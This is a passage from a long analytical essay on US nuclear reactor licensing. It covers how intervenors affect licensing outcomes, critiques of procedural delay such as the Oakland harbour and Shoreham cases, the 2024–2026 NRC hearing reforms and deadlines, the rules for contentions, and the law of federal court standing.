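The agencies almost never refused a licence. Hansell wrote in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a guide for intervenors that predates the Byron case, that the NRC had never denied one to a power plant. On its own, this is weak evidence of a ritual, because poor applications may have been held back before a final decision. A university may likewise fail very few doctoral candidates at the final examination because supervisors hold back the weak ones.

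Reactor applications did change before approval. Cohen studied 116 reactor units that utilities applied for between 1966 and 1974, and found that every application that had passed review by 1978 had done so only after design changes the agency required. After a contested review found that too many people lived near Newbold Island, New Jersey, the utility moved its plant to another site, Hope Creek. A count of refusals would miss these changes. Even an apparent refusal can be hard to classify. Murphy lists the reactor at Bodega Bay, near a California earthquake fault, as a permit that the AEC denied, but *Federal and State Responsibilities in the Environmental Control of Nuclear Power Plants* reports that the utility withdrew.

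It is much less clear that critics caused the changes. About 18% of the construction permit cases decided before 1977 had no opposition, and the staff required changes in those too. When intervenors raised issues, boards ruled against them most of the time, and a win usually meant more tests, some monitoring or a minor change. Cohen concluded that intervenors had a negligible effect on the design of the plants they opposed.

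Cohen did not think they were irrelevant, though. The staff seem to have prepared more carefully when they expected opposition, and boards often let people discuss an issue at length before ruling it out. Cases in which intervenors raised accident safety took about 11 months longer than others, after allowing for the year of application and the other issues raised. Complaints about procedure had no such effect. The delay suggests that the staff took accident questions seriously, but plants with real safety problems may have attracted those questions and would have taken longer anyway.

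Researchers could get better evidence by comparing successive drafts of applications for similar plants with and without organised opponents nearby. If companies fixed weak plans because they feared a challenge, the drafts should show more changes where a challenge was likely, mostly on subjects that a board would hear. Letters between companies and the staff would be even more useful, because they may mention questions that companies expected from intervenors, such as questions about welds. Researchers would also need to know why companies withdrew applications, because falling demand can end a project as easily as fear of a hearing.

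The 2026 change to the mandatory hearing might provide another test. If the old check on the staff's work was a ritual, reviews of uncontested reactors should stay about as thorough without it. If they get worse, the check probably helped, but it will be difficult to be sure because the NRC is also under pressure to license faster, which could have the same effect.

### What a lost hearing leaves behind

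A hearing that cannot change the licence may still be useful to the people who lose. Hansell described the hearing as the only forum for debating a plant's merits. Murphy cites an older argument that even a hearing before a non-technical examiner put the staff's reasons on the public record and pressed the staff and the company to prepare carefully.

Critics can then use the hearing record elsewhere. Ebbin and Kasper wrote about the core cooling hearing before it ended, so they could not see its outcome. The new standards applied to every commercial reactor, and Consolidated Edison shut down Indian Point 1, which had run for years, rather than install an expensive new cooling system. Cohen counts this among intervenors' effects on the whole industry, even though they rarely changed the plant under review.

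In a 1974 case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, the chairman of an AEC appeal board said that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined. The chairman was praising the agency's opponents, though an agency official has some reason to speak well of its hearings. People who were not parties sometimes raised useful points too. During the review of Hope Creek, the site chosen to replace Newbold Island, an outside participant pointed out that ships carrying liquefied natural gas regularly passed by.

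## The case that procedure buys delay rather than safety

Intervenors could rarely change a reactor's design, but they could delay its licence, and some observers think delay was the main thing that hearings and lawsuits gave them. On this view, a right to litigate over procedure helps anyone who gains from delay, even if their objection is weak. Nobody weighs the harm of failing to build something, because the people who would have used it seldom know they would have and have no reason to hire a lawyer.

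### Kagan and the Oakland harbour

Critics often call this system "adversarial legalism", a term coined by the Berkeley political scientist Robert Kagan. In *Do Lawyers Cause Adversarial Legalism?*, Kagan (1993) describes three features. The people in a dispute rely on formal rights and procedures, backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Their lawyers, rather than an official, gather most of the evidence and frame the questions. Decisions are unpredictable and reversible, so another round of argument is often worth paying for.

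A group that opposes a highway or an incinerator on principle may sue over gaps in the environmental impact statement. Such a suit can usually win only a better statement, but the group hopes the developer will give up while waiting. Kagan classed the lawyers who file these suits as "legal extortionists", along with lawyers who use the same tactics for companies. One study he cites found 100 damages suits against people who had criticised developers, police officers and others. The defendants won 80% of the suits that reached a ruling, so many of the plaintiffs probably just wanted to wear the critics out.

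Kagan's best-known case is the Port of Oakland, in California, which wanted to deepen its harbour for larger ships. Congress authorised the work in 1986, but a dispute followed over where to put the dredged mud. The Army Corps of Engineers first proposed San Francisco Bay. Later plans proposed a site off the coast, then another ten miles out, then a river delta. Environmental and fishing groups and a water agency challenged one plan after another in federal and state courts, and a settlement with some of the groups did not bind the rest. According to *The dredging dilemma*, container ships had to unload part of their cargo in Los Angeles and then wait outside Oakland for high tide.

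In 1992 the port got permission for a plan that put some of the mud in the Bay, where the Corps had originally wanted it. It finished the job in 1995, after nine years of litigation and delay. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes retell the story and quote Kagan's conclusion that no proceeding ever definitively found the disposal plans dangerous. That does not mean any proceeding found them safe. In *Rights Politics and Expertise*, Busch (2012) looked at Oakland in the years after Kagan's study and saw a better balance between rights, politics and expertise than Kagan had, "though hardly ideal".

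Kagan is more moderate than some of the people who cite him. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, he says litigation should play as small a part in regulation as possible but is essential when a builder has ignored the likely damage. He would put strict time limits on environmental analyses and move some land-use decisions from local governments to governors or federal agencies.

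### What a month of waiting costs

A hypothetical example shows the logic. Suppose a utility has spent $4 billion on a reactor that is ready to run, and pays 8% interest on that money. The interest is $320 million a year, or about $27 million a month. Staff and upkeep add $5 million a month, so each idle month costs about $32 million. An objector can spend $1 million on legal fees to keep a case going for a year, and the reactor cannot start until the case ends. If the objector wins, the utility must make a repair that costs $200 million.

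| | Weak objection | Strong objection |
|---|---|---|
| Objector's chance of winning | 5% | 50% |
| Twelve idle months | $380 million | $380 million |
| Utility's own lawyers | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost of the repair | $10 million | $100 million |
| Most the utility should pay to end the case now | $395 million | $485 million |

The strong objection is ten times as likely to succeed as the weak one, but it raises what the utility should be willing to pay by less than a quarter. Nearly all of the objectors' bargaining power comes from the delay they can cause. If an objector offers to drop the weak case in return for $100 million of extra cooling equipment, the utility should agree, even if the equipment does only $10 million worth of good.

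The example depends heavily on the plant having to wait. If the law lets a reactor run while the hearing continues, as it now can under a combined licence, most of the $380 million disappears. Delay also costs less early in a project. A utility that has spent only $40 million pays about $270,000 a month in interest and can much more easily afford to wait for a board's decision. The example therefore supports holding hearings early at least as much as keeping them short.

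It also assumes that objectors will settle in return for a concession. People who want no reactor at all will not settle for cooling equipment, and the utility then has to choose between paying for the delay and abandoning the plant. It assumes, too, that the utility bears the cost of the delay. If state regulators let the utility pass that cost on to customers, it has less reason to settle, and the customers pay for a dispute in which they had little say.

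### Bagley, Klein and Thompson

Kagan wrote mostly about lawsuits, but Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, applied a similar argument to the procedures that agencies must follow before they act. Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, was writing for fellow liberals, who he thought had come to value procedure for its own sake. Each required step takes staff time, and because the same few managers oversee many projects, even a small step can create a bottleneck. While the agency works through the steps, opponents lobby Congress and the White House, and an election or a new political appointee may end the chance to act. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, so agencies also avoid or weaken measures that are likely to end up in court.

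Delay in a reactor case keeps a plant from running, but in Bagley's main examples it keeps an agency from issuing rules, including safety rules. He worried that agencies would respond too slowly to new risks, and he listed drones, driverless cars and artificial intelligence among recent technologies. Slow procedure that helps an environmental group oppose a reactor may therefore hurt the same group when it wants a stricter limit on pollution.

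Bagley accepts that procedures have benefits, and he describes choosing how many to impose as finding the best balance. He also admits that there is little good evidence on how most of them affect that balance. His advice to treat every new procedure with suspicion therefore seems rather strong, though he would say that lawyers have long assumed the opposite on no better evidence.

*Abundance* (2025), by the liberal journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, brought the argument to a much larger audience. Klein and Thompson think the environmental laws of the 1970s answered a real problem, careless building, but now block the housing, railways and clean energy the country needs. Their main example is California's high-speed railway. According to a summary by EESI, an environmental policy institute, the first phases were supposed to cost $33 billion and open by 2020. The estimate for the line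 from Los Angeles to San Francisco is now $106 billion, and a shorter inland section will not open until 2033. The environmental review has gone on for 12 years.

A contractor told Klein that an extra year can add 5% to a project's cost. Even at that rate, twelve years of delay would raise the railway's cost from $33 billion to about $59 billion, which explains less than half of the increase. The railway also had other problems, such as having to negotiate with landowners one by one. Chad Syverson, an economist the two journalists interviewed, doubts that any single cause explains the long decline in American construction productivity.

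Klein and Thompson are more convincing about the harm caused by not building things. If a reactor stands idle, another plant has to supply the electricity, and if that plant burns coal or oil, people breathe the smoke. A court can send back an inadequate study of a reactor but can't order a utility to build the reactor. Still, this harm isn't always ignored. Since *Calvert Cliffs*, the agency has had to weigh a reactor's benefits against its environmental harm, and the utility has a strong incentive to describe those benefits generously.

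Projects that were built also did harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Abundant Blindspot* (2025) criticises Klein and Thompson for passing over what oil companies, mining companies and highway builders did before the rules existed. Anyone measuring the drawbacks of procedure has to guess how much of that damage would return without it.

### Shoreham

The Shoreham reactor on Long Island is a favourite example of a plant that opponents stopped after the money was spent. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced it in 1965. The Long Island Power Authority, the public body that New York State created to close it, puts the original estimate at $65 million and the final cost at nearly $5.5 billion. LILCO finished the plant in 1984, ten years late. It ran at low power for tests but never operated commercially.

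In May 1988, when the state was about to scrap the plant, The Christian Science Monitor's *Shoreham's sorry saga* called this a mistake in an area that needed more electricity. The following year, Governor Mario Cuomo and LILCO's chairman signed an agreement to close it. Customers had already paid for part of the plant through higher rates and kept paying afterwards. An opinion essay in Newsday says rates had risen 37% by the mid-1990s and that Long Islanders are still paying.

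For someone who holds the delay view, this is close to the worst possible outcome, because the company built a reactor, the public paid for it, and nobody got any electricity. In the example above, five idle years would cost about $1.9 billion.

But much of the cost came earlier and had other causes. By 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident, the estimate had already passed $1 billion and LILCO had put off completion until 1980, according to News 12, a local broadcaster. In a letter to Newsday, a reader blamed LILCO for enlarging the reactor and for planning several others that it never built. There were also construction faults; in 1983, for instance, the crankshaft of an emergency diesel generator broke during testing. Interest rates rose to well over 10% around 1980, which made each month of delay more expensive, whatever its cause. Demand for electricity was also growing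 more slowly than utilities had expected when they ordered their reactors in the 1960s, so there was less need to hurry.

Elected officials did the most to keep the finished plant from opening. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators wanted a workable emergency plan before a reactor could run at full power. In 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that people could not safely leave the area in an accident. State and local officials then refused to approve an evacuation plan, and without one the NRC would not license the plant for commercial operation (Los Angeles Times, *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, 1988). LILCO eventually got that licence, and someone quoted in the Long Island Press argues that the plant would have run if the state had not made its deal to close it.

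Shoreham is therefore weak evidence against licensing hearings. A county and a state had the power to refuse to cooperate, and their voters wanted them to use it. Their objection was also about safety, since Long Island is narrow and has few ways out. They may have exaggerated the danger, but a faster hearing would not have settled that disagreement about evacuation.

Ordinary reactor cases also provide some evidence against the delay view. If objectors could delay a review with any argument, complaints about procedure should have lengthened the reviews in Cohen's sample, but they did not.

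### Deadlines in the ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

The nuclear industry and the law firms that represent it hold a narrower version of the view, mostly about licensing time and fees. They have an obvious interest, because delay costs an applicant money and the NRC charges it by the hour for review. The applicant therefore gains from a faster decision even if a slower one would have found a fault. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that the reactor developer Oklo expected the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to cut its hourly licensing costs by half or more.

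The Act's main timetable covers combined licences for reactors of an already certified design, on or next to an existing nuclear site. As far as practicable, the NRC must finish its safety evaluation and environmental impact statement within 18 months of accepting the application, hold any hearings within two years, and decide within 25 months. If it is more than 90 days late, it must explain the delay to Congress, according to a summary by Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, reported that the NRC had finished writing the expedited procedures by December 2025.

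Congress also told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *NEPA, Permitting and Energy Roundup #2*, quotes an account in which this makes the NRC responsible for the dangers of not using nuclear power as well as those of using it. That would make the argument about things not built part of the regulator's mission. Utility Dive reported that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the change would commit the agency to the "bare minimum level of regulation".

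President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 May 2025. He justified it by stating that the government had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies completed, while the NRC had authorised far fewer since then, of which only two had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC's aversion to small risks and hourly fees that reward slow work. The order does not mention interest rates or demand, though both were major reasons the first wave of reactor orders ended.

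The order requires the NRC to set a limit of 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor of any type, and one year for deciding whether to keep an existing reactor running. The period starts with the first required step, so any hearing has to fit inside it, and it should pause only if the applicant fails to do its part. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until November 2026, to finish them. Its only instruction on hearings is "Streamline the public hearings process", which the NRC followed with new hearing rules in 2026.

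In the worked example, a firm deadline would limit the number of idle months and therefore most of the objector's bargaining power, whether the objection is good or bad. The order also caps the fees the NRC can collect, so the agency loses income if it runs late, but there is no similar penalty for missing a fault.

Some of the order has little to do with delay. It directs the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits and the underlying assumption that even a very small dose does some harm. Someone could want much faster hearings and still favor keeping the old limits. Because the NRC is changing both at about the same time, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible if reactors become cheaper or less safe.

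## Who may enter a nuclear licensing hearing, and on what issues

The deadlines the NRC adopted in 2026 apply to contested hearings, which outsiders must first qualify to enter. A petitioner, someone who asks to become an intervenor, must show that the project could affect them personally and submit at least one contention that the licensing board will accept. For people who live near the plant, submitting an acceptable contention is much harder than showing that the project could affect them.

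### From notice to appeal

Suppose that late in December 2026 the NRC accepts an application for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor of a new design upstream of the fishing club. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, inviting requests for a hearing. The club has 60 days to read the application, which may run to thousands of pages, and file a petition with its case for standing and its contentions.

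The NRC's test for standing resembles the one in federal court. A petitioner must show that the licence could cause them an injury, such as exposure to radiation after an accident, and that a ruling against the licence could prevent it. In cases about building or running a power reactor, though, boards presume that anyone living within about 50 miles has standing, with no need to calculate a dose. A group can rely on one such member who authorises it to represent them. A state, county or tribe with the plant inside its borders need not show standing. For smaller changes, such as an amendment to an existing licence, the 50-mile presumption applies only if the change could obviously cause harm off the site.

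Boards could also use their discretion to admit a helpful petitioner who lacked standing, but they almost never did. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), published on 3 March, proposed abolishing this option. It identified two cases since 2004 in which a board had used this discretion. The petitioner in one case turned out to have standing anyway, and the Commission overturned the board's decision in the other.

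The company and the NRC's staff normally have 25 days to answer the petition, and the club has a week to reply. The reply can't add evidence that the club could have supplied at the start. The board then rules on each contention, and the club becomes a party only on those the board admits.

The company then discloses documents relevant to the admitted contentions. The two sides file written testimony and rebuttals, and can suggest questions for the board to ask the witnesses. The board may then hold an oral session before it decides.

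The loser now has 20 days, instead of 25, to ask the commissioners to review the decision. The board's decision normally takes effect at once, so the company may already be building while the club appeals. After that the club can go to court, but *NRC v. Texas* (2025) generally limits that right to people the agency admitted as parties.

### What a contention must contain

The NRC's rule on contentions, 10 CFR 2.309(f)(1), has six requirements. Suppose that two members of the club each draft a contention about flooding. One writes:

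> The reactor is unsafe because the company has not taken flooding seriously, and climate change is making floods worse.

The other writes:

> Section 2.4 of the safety report underestimates the highest flood at the site because its river records leave out the flood of 1936. 10 CFR 52.79(a)(1)(iii) requires the company to consider the most severe natural events reported for the area. Our hydrologist calculates that the 1936 flood would have risen 1.5 metres above the floor of the emergency generator building.

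| The contention must | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| State a specific issue of law or fact | "Unsafe" could mean almost anything | The flood estimate is too low |
| Briefly explain its basis | Floods in general are getting worse | The records omit a known flood |
| Fall within the scope of the case | Unclear, since it may be about climate policy | It concerns this site and this licence |
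| Be material to a finding the NRC must make | Names no requirement | Names the rule the application must meet |
| Give supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources | Gives none | Gives a flood record and a hydrologist's calculation |
| Show a genuine dispute with the application, citing the disputed parts | Cites nothing | Cites section 2.4 and explains the error |

A board would reject the first draft even if floods did endanger the reactor. It would probably admit the second, with the records and the hydrologist's signed statement attached, without deciding whether the hydrologist was right. The hydrologist is the main practical difference between the two, because a member could learn about the 1936 flood at a library but would struggle to show what it meant for the generators.

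Scope rules also exclude many specific, well-supported objections. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's generic review of severe accidents for licence renewals (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). An opponent of one plant's renewal would need a waiver to reopen that subject. Design certification has a similar effect. If the company upstream had chosen a certified design, the club could still dispute the flood estimate for its river but not most features of the reactor.

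In March the NRC also proposed that petitioners name the legal requirement behind each contention and say whether it alleges an omission or an inadequacy. The club's second draft alleges an inadequacy. If the safety report had contained no flood estimate, the club could have alleged an omission, which is easier to prove. But the company could usually end that dispute by supplying an estimate, and the club would then need a new contention to challenge the number.

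### The reforms of 1989 and 2004

Before 1989, petitioners had to give the basis of a contention with reasonable specificity, but they did not have to produce supporting evidence. In 1980 an appeal board admitted a contention that a marine biomass farm, which would grow plants at sea for fuel, would be environmentally preferable to the Allens Creek reactor planned in Texas. The petitioner did not have to show at that stage that such a farm would work.

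The 1989 rule required petitioners to offer facts or expert opinion at the outset and to show a genuine dispute over something in the application. The NRC wanted hearings only on questions that deserved an "inquiry in depth". The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that petitioners would have to produce evidence before they had any right to obtain it from the company. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1990), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. The court reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act guarantees a hearing but sets few rules for how the NRC must run one. It allowed for a later challenge if the agency used the rule to exclude an issue that mattered to the licence.

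The fairness of the 1989 rule depends a good deal on where evidence of a flaw can be found. An outsider with an expert can find a bad flood estimate in a public safety report. Evidence of poor weld inspection, the sort of problem at issue at Byron, is more likely to be in a contractor's files or in the memory of somebody who worked there. To raise that kind of flaw, a petitioner needs leaked information or an inspection report that the NRC has already published.

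The 2004 rule changed the hearing procedures for petitioners who had been admitted. Reactor cases had generally used formal procedures, in which parties could question witnesses under oath before the hearing, send each other written questions and cross-examine at the hearing. The NRC made a less formal procedure, Subpart L, the normal one. Under Subpart L, compulsory disclosure replaced most of the parties' tools for seeking evidence, and the board did most of the questioning. A party could still cross-examine if the board found this necessary for an adequate record.

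Citizens Awareness Network, a New England anti-nuclear group, and others challenged the rule. The First Circuit upheld it in 2004 and found that Subpart L satisfied even the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for formal hearings. The court relied partly on the NRC's assurance that cross-examination would be available when needed, and warned that a court could reconsider the rule if the agency did not honor that assurance.

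Written testimony is often better than oral testimony for technical detail, since an engineer can check a calculation before submitting it, but it is less likely to expose doubts the witness would rather leave out. The 2004 rule kept formal procedures for certain reactor disputes that depended on a witness's motives or an eyewitness's credibility, but by 2026 nobody had used that exception, and the NRC proposed to delete it.

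### The 2026 hearing rule

The 2026 changes mainly concerned how long hearings take. The old model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary stage, but it usually took longer. Because that stage also had to wait for the staff's review, a case could easily overrun the 18-month limit in Executive Order 14300.

The March proposal aimed to complete most contested cases in 8 to 14 months. For most licence applications, it would have separated standing from contentions. The club would have had only 30 days to request a hearing and show standing, but for a reactor of new design it would have kept 60 days to submit its contentions. The company would have had to answer the contentions with evidence on the merits, and the club could have replied with more evidence. Any hearing would then have started as soon as practicable.

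Because the staff's safety evaluation may not exist by then, the NRC planned for two hearings if necessary. For a new reactor design, the first would end within 237 days of the notice. If new information then appeared, the club could file a new contention within 30 days, and that hearing would also fit within 18 months.

But the record would close on day 237, and after that a new contention would have to raise a significant issue and show that it would probably change the outcome. The staff have up to 18 months, or roughly 550 days, to finish. If they published their safety evaluation on day 400, a contention based on it would have to pass this stricter test. A late contention would also not delay the licence unless the board first agreed that the club had good cause for filing it late. The NRC wanted to stop opponents from delaying a licence by filing something new at the last moment. An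 intervenor could fairly reply that critics sometimes file late because the staff finished their analysis late.

The agency received 33 distinct comments and announced the final rule on 30 October. According to Gayed, it dropped the separate rulings on standing and contentions along with the fuller early filings, and allowed more time for some decisions. The rule creates three tracks:

| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion, from the notice |
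|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors without an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments that owners request | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Certain small increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

The Standard target is 25 days later than the equivalent date in the proposal. It is the sum of 60 days for the petition, 25 for the answers, 7 for the reply, 35 for the ruling on contentions and 135 for the hearing and the decision. The board can extend its deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances", whereas the proposal had required "unavoidable and extreme" circumstances for the final stage.

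A hearing can still start late if the staff can't yet take a position, or if a party plans to ask the board to dismiss the contention or decide it without a full hearing. The exception for the staff could be large, because the ruling on contentions is due about four months after the notice, when the staff may still be sending the company questions about its flood estimate.

The final rule also ended the staff's duty to assemble a file of documents for the hearing and excluded most internal text and voice messages from disclosure. The NRC argued in the proposal that its online library already holds the application and related letters, and that the staff are neutral while the company has a stake in the result. The library is more convenient than a reading room, but it is less useful for finding disagreements among the staff because it seldom includes their internal discussions.

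An officer or member of a group can appear for it without being an attorney, but one of the most sensitive parts of the March proposal would have allowed non-lawyers to represent only themselves. The NRC complained that non-lawyers often misunderstood its procedures and filed arguments that no board could consider. Under the proposal, the club would have had to hire a lawyer or have its members petition as individuals. Gayed reports that the final rule kept the right of non-lawyers to represent themselves, but the proposal had never threatened that right, so it is unclear whether the club's secretary can still speak for the club.

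Supporters point to the number of applications on the way: according to Orrick, the NRC expected at least 25 for new or renewed reactor licences in the near term. Pillsbury, a law firm that has long represented applicants, applauded the agency's efforts in its comments on the proposal. The NRC's chairman said the final rule "preserves public participation" while making hearings more efficient (Newsroom America). The agency estimates that applicants, petitioners and the NRC will together spend $46.5 million a year on contested cases, down from $59.9 million. At 15 proceedings a year, the average would drop from about $4 million to $3.1 million.

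Gayed, who writes for investors, thinks the final changes will help the rule survive a lawsuit because petitioners will find it harder to claim that the NRC shut them out. Even so, an opponent of a licence renewal now has 45 days instead of 60 to find an expert and write a contention. The shorter deadline will hardly affect a utility that has spent years preparing its application.

### The overhaul of the mandatory hearing

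The NRC replaced the old mandatory hearing, which had checked the staff's finished review, in two steps.

The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, a final rule published on 15 April 2026 and effective on 15 May, removed regulations that called for specific environmental findings at mandatory hearings. The agency did so because it believes these hearings do not require detailed findings (Morgan Lewis). According to an NRC announcement, the rule also clarifies that most references to hearings in the agency's regulations mean contested hearings. The announcement said that the Atomic Energy Act does not impose the deleted requirements. That reason alone would not have satisfied the judges in *Calvert Cliffs*, who based the boards' environmental duty on NEPA. NRC staff must still study environmental effects themselves.

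The June policy statement then turned the hearing itself into the early public meeting with a staff facilitator. The Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that the policy applies to applications already under review as well as to new ones. The NRC presents early participation as more useful than a check at the end. The timing could help a prospective intervenor, because the meeting will probably take place while the period for requesting a contested hearing is still open. The club could ask the staff which flood records they plan to examine and use the answer in its contention.

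TMIA also objects that the commissioners no longer have to take part. It adds that outsiders can still request a contested hearing after the staff finish their review, but may lose on procedural grounds. Outsiders are usually in a worse position than TMIA suggests, because the ordinary deadline for a request passes long before the review is complete, and anyone who waits for the staff's conclusions has to justify a late filing.

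### How often intervenors get in and win

The NRC's forecast for the new rule works out to about nine successful hearing requests and five evidentiary hearings a year from 2026 to 2030. These estimates do not cover how many intervenors would win.

Cohen's figures on how often intervenors won come from applications made between 1966 and 1974, when it was easier to get a contention admitted. Outright license refusals, like the short-lived one at Byron, have been very rare in any period.

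A fuller count would have trouble classifying cases that are neither clear wins nor clear losses. If the fishing club's contention leads the company to redo its flood estimate, the board may dismiss the contention because there is nothing left to decide. A table of rulings would list this as a loss for the club, even though the company might have moved the generators to higher ground as a result.

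The Louisiana Energy Services case is just as hard to classify. The company wanted to build a uranium enrichment plant between two mostly Black communities near Homer, Louisiana, and a local group, Citizens Against Nuclear Trash, intervened. In 1997 a board ruled against the licence, partly because the NRC's staff had not properly investigated whether race had influenced the choice of site. The commissioners reversed that part in 1998 but told the staff to look more closely at the plant's effects on the two communities, and the company withdrew its application the same month. The group had made its case under the formal procedures, which the NRC kept for enrichment plants in 2004. The October 2026 rule moves those plants to Subpart L as well.

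## Who may go to court

An outsider who loses before an agency can ask a federal court to review the decision, but must first show standing, which means a personal stake in the outcome. The Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to require an injury to the plaintiff that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling would probably remedy.

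If the NRC licenses the reactor upstream of the fishing club and the club sues, a member who fishes the river every week can say that warm water from the plant will kill the fish. The plant cannot run without the licence, so the licence causes the harm, and a court could prevent that harm by setting the licence aside. A member who lives 1,000 miles away and thinks reactors are a mistake has no such claim. As in an NRC hearing, the club needs only one member who qualifies.

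Injury is usually the hardest part to prove. It must be concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and already happening or imminent. Causation is difficult to prove when the harm depends on what other people will do. In a 1996 case summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1996), environmental groups complained that the Treasury had not written an impact statement before allowing a tax credit for a fuel additive made from ethanol. They expected the credit to lead farmers to grow more crops for ethanol and pollute neighbouring wildlife areas. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the groups could not sue because they had not shown that farmers near the areas they visited would respond to the credit.

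The Constitution does not spell out any of these requirements. In *The Evolution of Standing and the Need for Foundational Realism*, Mermel (2025) argues that the three-part test lacks a firm constitutional basis and that the Court has cited its own past cases selectively to suggest otherwise.

### From Storm King to Duke Power

Until the 1960s, people who challenged an agency usually had to show that they would lose money or that the agency had violated one of their legal rights. Four cases loosened this requirement.

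*Scenic Hudson* (1965), the source of Judge Wright's umpire comparison, concerned a hydroelectric plant that Consolidated Edison wanted to build at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson. The Federal Power Commission said the opponents had no economic injury. The appeals court held that groups with a record of caring for the area's scenery and recreation counted as "aggrieved" under the Federal Power Act, and it sent the licence back to the Commission.

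In *United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), viewers in Jackson, Mississippi, accused a television station of discriminating against Black people in its programmes. The Federal Communications Commission would not let them contest the station's licence, since it normally heard only from competitors and from broadcasters whose signals might suffer interference. The D.C. Circuit ruled that responsible representatives of the audience could take part, because the commission could not always protect listeners on its own.

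The Supreme Court was more cautious in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a California valley. It accepted that spoiled scenery can be an injury, but ruled that the Sierra Club could not sue because it had relied on its long interest in conservation and had not said that any of its members used the valley. The club easily fixed this by amending its complaint.

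*Duke Power* (1978) went furthest in allowing people to sue. People living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged the federal law that capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. The Court let them sue because it counted the plants' warm water and routine radiation as injuries and found that the companies would probably not have built the plants without the cap. It did not decide whether the risk of an accident would have been enough, and it upheld the cap. The link between warm water and a liability cap is rather loose, and I doubt that later justices would have accepted it.

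### Lujan and after

The Court tightened the test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The government had decided that federal agencies need not consult about endangered species when they paid for projects abroad, and Defenders of Wildlife challenged that decision. Two of the group's members had visited habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return "some day", but had no plans to go. The Court found no imminent injury and ruled that Congress could not waive the injury requirement by letting any person sue.

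*Lujan* also left an important exception for NEPA cases. Someone who lives next to a proposed dam can sue over a missing impact statement without proving that the study would have changed the decision. The neighbour must still have a real interest at risk, but causation and timing are much easier to show.

In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), by contrast, the Court allowed the plaintiffs to sue. A company had repeatedly released more mercury into a South Carolina river than its permit allowed, though the trial judge found no proof of harm to the river. Neighbours said they had stopped swimming and fishing there because they were afraid of the water. The Court held that the plaintiffs had to show injury to themselves, not to the river, and that a reasonable fear that changed their behaviour was enough.

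In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged a rule that exempted small forest projects from public comment and appeal. They had already settled their dispute over the one project whose site a member was sure to visit. They argued that at least one of their hundreds of thousands of members was bound to visit another affected forest. A five-justice majority held that they could not sue without naming a member who would visit a particular affected forest.

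*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) was equally strict about secret surveillance. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups believed the government was probably intercepting their calls to contacts abroad, and some had paid for flights to avoid using the telephone. The Court said the threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they only suspect. In a footnote, it admitted that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, so the standard is less settled than the opinion's main text suggests.

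The plaintiffs in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) were doctors who opposed abortion and objected to looser rules on the drug mifepristone. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, and the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed their case. According to *Re-Thinking Standing Doctrine for the Common Good*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a plaintiff must first answer "What's it to you?" and cannot be "a mere bystander".

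Courts have not been uniformly strict since. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers won the right to challenge California's car emission rules because the Court thought cancelling the rules would probably increase fuel sales. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, worried that people would think wealthy interests get into court more easily than ordinary citizens. Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Grants Motion to Dismiss* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that young people lacked standing in a climate case. But two days later a judge in Hawaii applied the same rule to the federal government, which had tried to stop the state from suing fossil fuel companies. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026) says the judge would not accept a guess about the effects of a lawsuit not yet filed.

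### Two to four skin cancers

Many of the harms critics worry about are risks, and nobody can say in advance who will suffer. The D.C. Circuit made the clearest attempt to treat such a risk as an injury in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). A treaty required the United States to stop producing methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, except for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) thought the agency's exemptions were too generous. Its expert predicted the exemptions would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

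The court dismissed the case in March 2006 because it considered each member's annual risk trivial. Then the agency's own expert explained that a lifetime figure made more sense, and in August the judges changed their minds. An industry expert put a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 200,000, and the agency put it at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members:

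- 500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5 cancers
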